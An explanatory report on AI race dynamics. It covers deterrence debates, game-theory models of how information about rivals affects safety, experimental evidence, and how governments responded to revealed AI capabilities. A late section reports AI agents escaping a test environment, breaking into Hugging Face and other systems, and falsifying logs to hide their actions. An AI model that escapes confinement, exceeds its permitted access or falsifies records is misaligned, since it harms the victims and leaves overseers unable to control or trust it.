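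Another objection is that an attack on a rival's data centres could lead to the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens a preventive attack on a country that has not attacked anyone. That country might respond with strikes of its own. Supporters can answer that covert sabotage leaves both governments room to avoid a public confrontation, as American and Soviet leaders did over the Soviet pilots in Korea. This works only while the sabotage stays secret or deniable, and a bombed building in Texas or Inner Mongolia would appear on commercial satellite images within days.

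The Gulf attacks are weak evidence for either side. They show that a government will attack data centres, but Iran was already at war. It said it was responding to military support the sites were giving at the time, and did not claim to be preventing a superintelligence. An isolated strike on a peaceful rival's most valuable computers would be a much bigger decision, and no government is known to have made it.

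A project might also survive the loss of one building. Pilz and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained large models with chips spread over several campuses. If governments come to expect sabotage, they will have more reason to disperse their compute, or to put it underground as Iran did with centrifuges at Fordow. A buried data centre would still need a large power supply and a way to release heat, so analysts might find it. But its owner would have a strong reason to hide the kinds of permits, delivery dates and chip counts that made the estimates at Abilene much better than a guess.

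## Does learning that AI rivals are close make developers less careful?

A developer can estimate how close a rival is from a count of the rival's chips or a leaked test score. It might spend more time on safety if it learns that it is far ahead, and less if it learns that it is barely ahead. Outsiders can rarely watch a developer make this choice, so most of the evidence comes from game theory.

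In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can move faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, and it grows as they learn more.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager generalised the 2016 model, in which the best performer always wins, by letting luck affect the outcome. They found that making rivals' capabilities public then often makes a race safer.

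### How the race works

In the model, two states compete to build a dangerous technology. Each starts with a research capability, x, between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the technology works without causing a disaster if that state wins. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety, k = x − s.

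A state that wins safely gets 1, and both states get 0 in a disaster. If its rival wins safely, a state gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much a state loses when its rival wins. With η = 0.9, a state gets 0.1 when its rival wins safely, which is little better than a disaster.

The chance that state i beats state j is

P(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

Here m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 99% when it is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when a field is new and nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the new technology refines an old one.

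They compare three conditions. With no information, neither state knows even its own capability. With private information, each knows only its own. With public information, each knows both.

### What happens when both sides know the gap

The effect of publicity is easiest to see in a race that the better performer always wins. If both states know that the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.11, which leaves an 89% chance of disaster. A leader ahead by 0.6 chooses 0.67, which reduces the chance to 33%.

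The leader in the close race cannot be more careful, because the laggard would overtake it. The laggard chooses a safety level of 0.011, which makes its performance exactly equal to the leader's. At that level it is indifferent between winning, which gives it a 0.011 chance of a prize worth 1, and losing, which gives it a 0.11 chance of a prize worth 0.1. If the leader raised its safety even slightly, the laggard could win with slightly more safety than before, and would then prefer winning to losing.

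Openness can make a race safer if the rival is well behind, but far more dangerous if the rival is close. Suppose the leader's capability is 1. When capabilities are private, the leader would choose a safety level of 1/(1 + η), or 0.53. Making them public raises its safety level to 0.67 if the rival's capability is 0.4, but cuts it to 0.11 if the rival's capability is 0.9.

These effects partly cancel out across all possible pairs of rivals. The table applies the model's formulas to a perfectly decisive race with η = 0.9. A larger μ means capabilities vary more widely.

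| Maximum capability, μ | Disaster risk with no information | With private information | With public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |

In every row, the safest condition is the one in which states know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A state in that position cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, and when capabilities vary widely it usually would not. But states could hardly adopt this ignorance as a policy, because a state that is building a technology will learn something about its own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this condition as a limiting case and expect real states to know more.

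The choice between private and public information is more realistic. With private information, the main danger comes from pairs of weak states, because a state that knows it is weak cuts safety precautions to stay in the race. Making the information public shifts the danger to pairs with similar capabilities, even if both states are strong. As capabilities become more varied, weak pairs become rare faster than closely matched pairs do, which is why public information looks worse in the last row.

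### Why luck makes publicity safer

In the model, two states that know they are exactly level each choose a safety level of 2/(m·η), up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, that is 0.11 when m is 20, 0.37 when m is 6, and 1 when m is 2. Tied rivals are more careful when m is low because luck then decides more of the race, so cutting safety adds little to a state's chance of winning.

States with private information adjust their safety less when decisiveness falls, because each expects its rival to be some distance ahead or behind, where a little more luck hardly changes its chance of winning. Public information therefore becomes safer once decisiveness is low enough. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness (m) is above 6 and safer when it is below 6.

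Above that point, public information does not add much danger in their example. Solving the model at m = 10 gives a disaster risk of about 52% under public information. Under private information, the risk rises steadily with decisiveness but never passes 49%, the figure in the table. As m grows further, the public risk falls until it almost equals the private risk. Secrecy or openness therefore matters less here than decisiveness.

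Nobody has measured m, η or μ for AI, and a change in any of them can reverse the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that decisiveness is hard to quantify and suggest judging it by how certain the competitors sound. By that test, developers who can predict how much a model will improve with more computing power are in a more decisive race than those still searching for a method that works. But winning an AI race is much less clearly defined than winning the race in the model, because AI companies overtake each other repeatedly and several can profit at once.

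They also find that safety falls further when the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster, as it could if several companies tested dangerous models before one of them won. Each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it has less reason to be careful.

### A leak that informs only one side

A spy may tell one government about its rival while the rival learns nothing. Like most unilateral exposure, this doesn't fit the public condition, in which both capabilities are common knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not study this case, but their formulas can be extended to it. Suppose the leader's capability is 1 and the laggard's is 0.9, that the better performer always wins, and that a state that has learned nothing behaves as it would under private information.

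| Who knows both capabilities | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Leader | 0.53 | 47% |
| Only the leader | Leader | 0.57 | 43% |
| Only the laggard | Laggard | 0.43 | 57% |
| Both, and each knows that the other does | Leader | 0.11 | 89% |

A leader with a good spy can be slightly more careful because it knows exactly how much performance it needs to win, while a laggard with one cuts safety just enough to overtake a leader that does not expect it. Publication is far more dangerous than either change. Once it is public that the race is close, each developer has to allow for the other's response, and each one's cuts to safety push the other to cut more. In a very decisive race, a newspaper story about two evenly matched AI developers could therefore do harm even if each had already secretly discovered the other's progress.

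If the laggard were at 0.4, publication would again lead to a safer result than mutual ignorance, because the leader could keep its safety level at 0.67. But the published information would have to be accurate, because a laggard that successfully bluffed about being close would frighten the leader into cutting its safety needlessly.

### What the nuclear and space races can show

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases, but none of them is a good test of it. They describe the American missile buildup during the missile-gap years as a risky response by a country that wrongly believed it was behind. But the buildup doesn't show that the United States built missiles less carefully, and it kept adding them after it learned that it was ahead. Their example of a close public race is the one after Sputnik, but the launch also frightened the public and damaged American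 prestige, so it is hard to isolate the effect of knowing the gap.

South Africa's nuclear programme, which Emery-Xu and colleagues use as an example, does not show that secrecy can prevent a close race, because South Africa had no close rival trying to beat it to a bomb. They also call its weapons thermonuclear, but the weapons were simpler fission bombs. Their remaining case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states that know they are far behind do not try to catch up. But these states have other reasons not to try, because the treaty offers them civilian nuclear technology and they risk punishment if they cheat.

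The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bomb, is a better illustration because its scientists discussed a possible global disaster. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was very unlikely, but he and some colleagues remained worried until the first test in 1945.

Decisiveness seems to have risen during the project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. It then spent far more on the bomb, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that it gave relatively less attention to safety. This fits the model, but the country had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have made it hurry anyway.

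Better information about Germany might have slowed the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, later said that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In the model's terms, publicity would have shown that the gap was wide. But information that removes the original reason for a race may arrive too late to stop it. According to the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, the project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

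### Learning that a rival has stopped

Developers may also want to know whether their rivals have slowed down. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two such companies could stop without an agreement. In their model, each company improves its technology at the same constant speed until it stops for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The chance of a disaster that ends both companies' profits depends on how advanced the leading company's technology is, and development adds no more risk once both have stopped.

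A company that is level with its rival compares how fast continuing would raise its profits, if the rival stood still, with the annual risk of disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that continuing raises profits at 8% a year, and that the risk starts at 2% a year and doubles every 21 months. The risk reaches 8% after about three and a half years. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither will continue past that point.

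At the threshold, a company whose rival has stopped would rather stop too, because the extra profit no longer justifies the danger. Each company therefore knows that if it stops, the other will see this and follow, so neither has to trust the other's good intentions. But the threshold is not necessarily safe. In the example, the companies reach it after three and a half years of rising risk, and both might have earned more by stopping together earlier.

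If news of a stop arrives late, a company that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps advancing and the disaster risk continues. If the news is very slow, racing forever can be an equilibrium, where neither company can do better by changing only its own plan. Faster news rules this out, but each company still prefers the other to stop first, so both may hold out for a while. Faster news clearly helps in this version of the model, where each company is sure that the other is rational. Under certain conditions, the average overshoot past the threshold shrinks towards zero as the delay does.

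### When faster detection makes stopping harder

The result changes if a company suspects that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival crazy, and define trust by how likely a company thinks it is that its rival is rational. There are three levels of trust:

- With low trust, both companies race until the disaster happens, in every equilibrium.
- With medium trust, there is an equilibrium in which rational companies stop together at once, but also one in which they never stop.
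- With high trust, a company may be willing to stop first. Rational companies might still race forever, but the highest possible chance of this falls as trust rises.

How much trust is enough depends on how fast the news travels. The table uses the paper's example, in which racing causes a disaster after one year on average and future profits are discounted at 10% a year. The paper does not specify the unit of time, so reading it as years is an interpretation. Each company believes there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The values are in years of current profit.

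| Average delay before a stop is detected | Stop now, expecting a rational rival to stop too | Keep going until news arrives that the rival has stopped | Stop first, before a rival that waits for news | Never stop, against a rival that never stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 12 months | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of 40 months, the two companies can stop together. A company that kept going until it had proof that its rival had stopped would risk disaster for a long time, so waiting for proof is worth 1.45, less than the 1.51 from stopping at once.

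When the delay falls to a year, waiting for proof becomes the better choice, at 1.65. A company no longer has to stop without knowing whether its rival will, because it can continue for a few more months and find out. But its rival reasons the same way, so neither stops and neither gets the proof it is waiting for. Better monitoring therefore removes the equilibrium in which both stop.

With a delay of six months, a company can gain by stopping first, because a rational rival will see the stop soon enough to follow before a disaster is likely. This raises the value of stopping first to 1.20, just above the 1.18 from never stopping. In this example, early stopping is possible only when the average delay is longer than about 28 months or shorter than about seven.

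It returns in a weaker form, because one company now has to go first and the other follows. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the chance of two rational companies racing forever is at most 90% with the six-month delay and at most 30% with instant detection. The actual chances could be lower, but these limits show that fast monitoring alone does not guarantee a stop when trust is this low.

### Capability and stopping are different facts

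Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman warn against information about rivals and Fudenberg and Koh mostly welcome it, but they are writing about different kinds of information. In the models of Armstrong and his colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, states learn how capable their rival is, and can use this to work out how much safety they must give up to win. In *Racing to Ruin*, companies learn whether their rival has stopped, which lets them slow down without being left behind.

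A test score showing that two AI companies are level could therefore make both less careful, whereas proof that one had halted training could encourage the other to halt. Some leaks might reveal both kinds of information. For example, a memo might show that a company had paused its most advanced model because it was unsafe, and that the model was far better than anything its rival had. The rival might welcome the pause, or it might use the time to catch up.

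Outsiders can learn more easily how capable a company's AI is than whether the company has halted training. They can test any model it sells and estimate its computing power from its data centres, but the data centres may look the same after training stops. Unilateral exposure is therefore likely to reveal more about how close rivals are, which can make a close race dangerous, than about whether they have stopped, which could help to end it.

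### Hidden models and the time it takes to catch a cheat

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so the public record of their capabilities is always out of date. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study how this delay affects companies that would like to slow down together. They assume that a company can slow down or speed up at any time, including after a pause, and that safety research advances more slowly than a company can develop AI at full speed. They also assume that disaster is a risk only when the most advanced deployed model is ahead of safety research.

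The two companies could both advance at the speed of safety research, an arrangement Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Each threatens to race if it catches the other going faster. When models stay hidden for a time before release, a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps benefiting from that lead after the rival responds. Cheating becomes more tempting the longer models stay hidden.

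At moderate levels of risk, pacing can last only if the delay stays within some limit. To use invented numbers, suppose safety research moves at half of full speed and future profits are discounted at 10% a year. A year of development at full speed raises a company's profits by about 30% and lowers its rival's by about a quarter.

| Annual risk of disaster once AI is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which pacing can survive |
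|---|---|
| 2% | Pacing cannot survive at any delay |
| 3% | 6 months |
| 4% | 19 months |
| 5% | 31 months |
| 15% or more | Pacing can survive at any delay |

The more dangerous the technology, the longer a rival can take to notice cheating before cheating becomes worthwhile, because a company that cheats is also exposed to the risk it creates. If the risk is 2%, a company gains by cheating even if its rival notices immediately, so openness about internal models cannot help. If the risk is 15%, a company would rather keep pace with safety research whatever its rival does. Openness makes the most difference when the risk is between these levels.

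Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, follow their research. Disclosure can help here, despite the risks of publishing capabilities in the earlier models, because both companies already have an agreed speed in mind and can use each new fact about a rival's AI models to check whether it is keeping to that speed. Without such an understanding, they would learn only who was ahead.

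Leaks by outsiders could also shorten the delay before a rival discovers cheating, but they are unpredictable. A company will be less tempted to cheat if it expects its rival to find out soon, so regular reports from an evaluator should do more good than occasional leaks. The theoretical model also assumes that AI models are harmless until they are released. If a company can lose control of an unreleased model, or thieves can steal it, hidden progress is dangerous even when nobody is cheating.

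Openness makes pacing possible in this model but does not guarantee it. Whatever the delay, there is also an equilibrium in which both companies race because each expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the companies care only about profits. A company that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to hold back.

### People playing at an AI race

Evidence of how people behave in such races is thin. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes 43 sessions of a role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising, held over about four years up to 2024. Races between players tended to be destabilising, and players sometimes reached international agreements that did not hold up well. These are the impressions of people who ran the games, and they did not compare players who knew about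 their rivals' progress with players who did not. Companies have also released much more capable models since the sessions ended.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) gives more precise results from a controlled experiment. Participants recruited online each ran a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more points immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, far more than either could earn in a single round.

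Unsafe choices increased a player's chance of losing everything after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player's actual risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they chose unsafe development, so someone in the 60% group who chose it in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs.

The predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance failed. They expected people to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, which is close to nothing. How much risk a person accepted in a separate gambling task did not predict unsafe choices either. They added the 10% group later, and its members chose unsafe development somewhat more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.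 (One figure caption states the opposite, but the test statistics and the regression results agree that unsafe choices were more common in the 10% group.)

The finding in the title came from a search for other patterns after those predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. If a player had just chosen safe development, their odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen unsafe development. For example, if the chance of an unsafe choice was 50% after the opponent played safe, it would be about 65% after the opponent played unsafe.

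The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. Among players who had themselves just chosen unsafe development, the estimated effect was the opposite, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that did not separate players by their previous moves found no clear effect of position.

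Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Players got ahead largely by making unsafe choices, so the leaders included many people inclined to take risks anyway. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the results as the effect of one round's choice on the next. The imitation result has a similar problem, but it is consistent across their main analyses.

Even a firm result would be hard to apply to states. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas the models of AI races are about disasters that hurt both sides. A government also has advisers, laws and many rivals, and makes decisions over years. More than half the players came from two countries, South Africa and Poland, and we have no reason to think they would act like defence ministers or the heads of AI companies.

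The experiment also cannot show whether exposure makes a race more dangerous, because every player could see the opponent's last move, accumulated risk and position throughout. A test of exposure would have to show the opponent's position to some pairs and hide it from others. It would also need a group that saw only whether the opponent had slowed down, to separate the effects of the two kinds of information in the models.

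## How have rivals reacted when AI capabilities were revealed?

Several governments have already had to respond when a rival's AI turned out to be better, or harder to control, than they had thought. Their responses are as hard to interpret as the American response to China's missile silos, because a government may already have been preparing a budget that it announced after a revelation. Comments are also much easier to find than decisions. Commentators have called at least two AI systems a "Sputnik moment", but a government that agrees may still not change its policy.

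### AlphaGo and the Chinese plan of 2017

AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London-based laboratory DeepMind, played Go, a board game that originated in China and had long been too complex for computers to play well. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in all three games of their match in Wuzhen, in eastern China.

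In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google's business in China, later called AlphaGo the country's Sputnik moment. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI gave better evidence of AlphaGo's effect when the plan appeared, telling the *New York Times* that its defeat of Lee Sedol had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians.

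The match against Ke Jie came too late to explain the plan, since a national strategy takes much longer than two months to write. The match against Lee Sedol fits the timing better, but the State Council had already named AI as one of 11 priorities in its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015. A three-year programme to carry out the AI part of that policy followed in May 2016. Chinese officials could also follow the example of the Obama administration, which published reports on AI strategy in October 2016. According to the plan, the leading developed countries were already treating AI as a matter of competitiveness and national security.

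AlphaGo therefore probably made an existing policy more urgent and more ambitious, but we can't say how much smaller the plan would have been without it. The official order most clearly tied to AlphaGo was about censorship. According to a leaked instruction, the authorities told Chinese websites not to broadcast the Ke Jie match live.

### Washington after DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests of mathematics and programming. Anybody could download it. DeepSeek said it had trained R1's predecessor at a low cost, which made investors wonder whether AI companies needed so many expensive chips. A week later the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. President Trump said R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry.

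People in Washington were already talking about a race before R1 came out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a congressional commission on China that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as the most competent people. On 3 January 2025 Microsoft announced that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year. OpenAI and its partners presented their $500 billion Stargate project the day after R1 came out, too soon for it to be a response. On 23 January, four days before the market panic, Trump ordered his officials to remove regulations that might slow AI development and to write an action plan within 180 days. He had promised during his campaign to repeal his predecessor's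 AI rules.

The clearest statement that R1 made anyone hurry came from a company, OpenAI. On the day of the panic, its head, Sam Altman, wrote that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and "we will pull up some releases". This is close to what the race models predict when a leader discovers that its rival is just behind, though Altman did not say that OpenAI would test its models less. He may also have been reassuring investors. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but Altman had already said in December that it would come out around the end of January.

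R1 also seems to have changed what American companies built. Within days Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed, and that August the company released two models that people could download and run themselves. In its action plan, published in July, the government encouraged American developers to do the same, partly to keep other countries from coming to depend on Chinese models. The plan would have existed without R1, but officials might have worried less about free Chinese models if none had been so good.

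Most official decisions after R1's release aimed to restrict the rival. The US Navy and NASA told their staff not to use DeepSeek's services, and Texas banned them from state devices. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app, and Australia barred it from government systems. These measures were mainly about users sending data to a Chinese company, a worry that had already led governments to ban TikTok from official phones.

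In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. DeepSeek's R1 had given supporters of tighter controls a new argument, but the Biden administration had tightened the rules in 2022, 2023 and 2024, before R1 was released. The Trump administration then reversed course, agreeing in July to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again and saying in December that it would also allow sales of the more powerful H200. Rendall and colleagues see this repeated loosening as evidence that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. A government convinced that it might lose everything to China would be unlikely to sell it these chips.

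### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The company gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems, and did not release the model to the public.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined how well Mythos could carry out cyberattacks. It would have wanted to test any leading model, so this was hardly a change of policy. We have no Chinese budget, directive or official statement that can be traced to Mythos, and any from allied governments might have been issued anyway.

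We can infer little from the lack of a documented reaction in this case. A government that feared the model would search its own networks for flaws, and one that envied it might tell its military hackers to build something similar, but neither would have a reason to publicise the order. What Anthropic revealed also partly resembled the clandestine capabilities that Green and Long describe, because an attacker can use a software flaw only until somebody repairs it. By announcing the model, Anthropic warned everyone to start looking for flaws. Repairs to shared software can protect Chinese users as well as American ones, but the organisations with early access could repair their own systems first.

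### China's missing supercomputers

Owners enter their supercomputers in the Top500 ranking voluntarily, by reporting their performance on a standard test. For years China was proud to take part. Its Tianhe-2 held first place from June 2013, and by November 2019 China had 228 machines on the list, more than any other country. As we saw, American sanctions probably explain why China stopped submitting machines in 2022, but the sequence of events is more complicated than China publishing its results, the United States punishing it and China then withdrawing.

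The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 ran on processors made by the American company Intel. In 2015 the United States blocked Intel from supplying more of them for an upgrade, saying that Chinese centres were using such machines for work on nuclear weapons. The supercomputer ranking had publicised Tianhe-2, but American officials could have learned about the chips from Intel. China kept entering the ranking, and in June 2016 it took first place again with an even faster machine, Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed processors.

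Two later rounds of sanctions, in 2019 and 2021, targeted the Chinese companies that designed such processors. Some of these companies depended on foreign factories, which could stop manufacturing for them. After that, details of a new supercomputer might have helped Washington identify the next supplier to sanction. This risk explains better than the first sanctions why China became quieter, and why that happened several years after 2015.

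By 2021, specialists believed that China had at least two supercomputers fast enough to challenge for first place in the ranking, though neither was listed. That November, Chinese researchers won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award, for a calculation run on one of them. The machine's owners were apparently willing to let scientists publicise results while keeping its official score and some details of its construction secret.

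In November 2025, the fastest Chinese machine on the Top500 was still Sunway TaihuLight, then nine years old. The sanctions are still the best explanation for China's withdrawal from the list, but the Chinese government has never confirmed this. It might also have decided that a public ranking no longer suited a programme with military uses, which would have been reasonable even without sanctions.

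### The databases that closed in 2023

Foreign researchers used to learn a lot about China's armed forces from commercial databases of company records, patents and government purchases. In June 2022, for example, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a study of the Chinese military's orders for AI chips. American companies had designed nearly all the chips that the center could identify in public purchasing records. That October, the United States restricted exports of such chips to China.

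In the spring of 2023 some of this information became harder to obtain. Wind, a Shanghai company that sells financial and business data, cut some foreign customers off from part of its service. CNKI, the largest Chinese database of academic papers, told foreign universities that from 1 April they would lose access to material including dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. In May the *Wall Street Journal*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that American think-tank studies had helped persuade Beijing to impose the limits.

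This is fairly good evidence that the studies prompted the Wind restrictions, but much weaker evidence that they prompted those on CNKI. The *Journal*'s sources claimed to know why officials had acted, and the studies had used the same kind of records that became unavailable. But the sources were anonymous, and the Chinese authorities did not confirm the story. CNKI said it was complying with rules on sending data abroad, which had come into force in September 2022. The government had also been investigating CNKI's data security since June 2022, and it widened its anti-espionage law in April 2023. Some restrictions would therefore probably have come without the studies, though perhaps later or with more exceptions.

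The closures are an example of the disclosure dilemma, in which publishing a secret can mean losing its source. An intelligence agency can weigh that loss against the value of publishing, because it controls both the secret and the source. A think tank that uses a public database may get the credit for a good report, but if the database is then closed, all researchers lose access. Each institute therefore has too little reason to hold back, even if researchers as a group would prefer it to.

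Neither company closed its service to all foreign customers, and some researchers have relied on colleagues inside China or on saved copies. We have no reliable account of which records foreign subscribers could still see in 2026, or whether Beijing has relaxed any of the limits.

### The agents that broke out

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, announced that intruders had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI discovered that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment it thought was isolated. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to hide what they had done.

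On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly. VOA reports that the Australian government later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These revelations concerned accidents and came from developers and victims, who had no obvious reason to make the agents look more obedient or more harmless than they were.

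Some company heads then asked for a slower race. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Two days later Trump dismissed new restrictions and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

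Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, nevertheless agreed to a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of advanced AI, and to a channel through which each government could contact the other about AI incidents. The White House announced both on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. China confirmed them the next day in *Urgent* (2026), a four-sentence dispatch from its state news agency, Xinhua.

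The American text of the agreement calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text calls it an AI dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that it respected the American wording. More importantly, Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) points out that the White House document leaves out how the channel will work, which agencies will run it and what sort of incident should trigger a call.

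On 26 September, the day after the announcement, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Neither government had promised to build anything more slowly or to let the other inspect anything, so he wasn't contradicting himself.

### Did the November exchange take place?

The two governments had already talked about AI once that September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to a spokesman for China's commerce ministry quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the two sides. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council promised one "in November 2026", according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

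On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

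Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Xi said they should work together against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remained under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later told CNBC the presidents had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement.

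When the presidents spoke, officials were still preparing the separate exchange that the governments had promised. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, gives 27 November as its date, and Caixin's *中美人工智能對話，下一步該谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published three days earlier, still describes it as due that month. We have no confirmation that it took place. The two sides may have met without announcing it, but both governments had been quick to publicise the earlier talks.

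On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which had let Chinese companies rent computing power they could not buy. China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents held hands and hugged while their governments remained divided over chips and export controls.

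### Did the accidents lead to the talks?

No official on either side is on record as saying that the escaped agents frightened the two governments into talking, and neither of the September texts mentions Hugging Face, OpenAI or any particular incident. The closest official link comes from Bessent, who said before the summit that the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks. Arab48 reports that the risks he named included the behaviour of uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. He was speaking two months after hundreds of agents had broken into Hugging Face, so his audience would almost certainly have thought of that incident.

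Outside experts have made the connection more directly. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be if an AI agent accessed websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. The article presents the Hugging Face and Australian breaches as examples of that risk. Triolo was suggesting a possible use for the channel, not reporting why the governments had created it.

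Some kind of dialogue would probably have happened without the accidents. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, so the September talks were only the first to be held as part of the trade negotiations. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 agreement was also part of a much larger deal. Mint lists a $30 billion arrangement to reduce tariffs and a new trade council among the other results. Two presidents who wanted a successful summit would have welcomed an easy agreement on AI.

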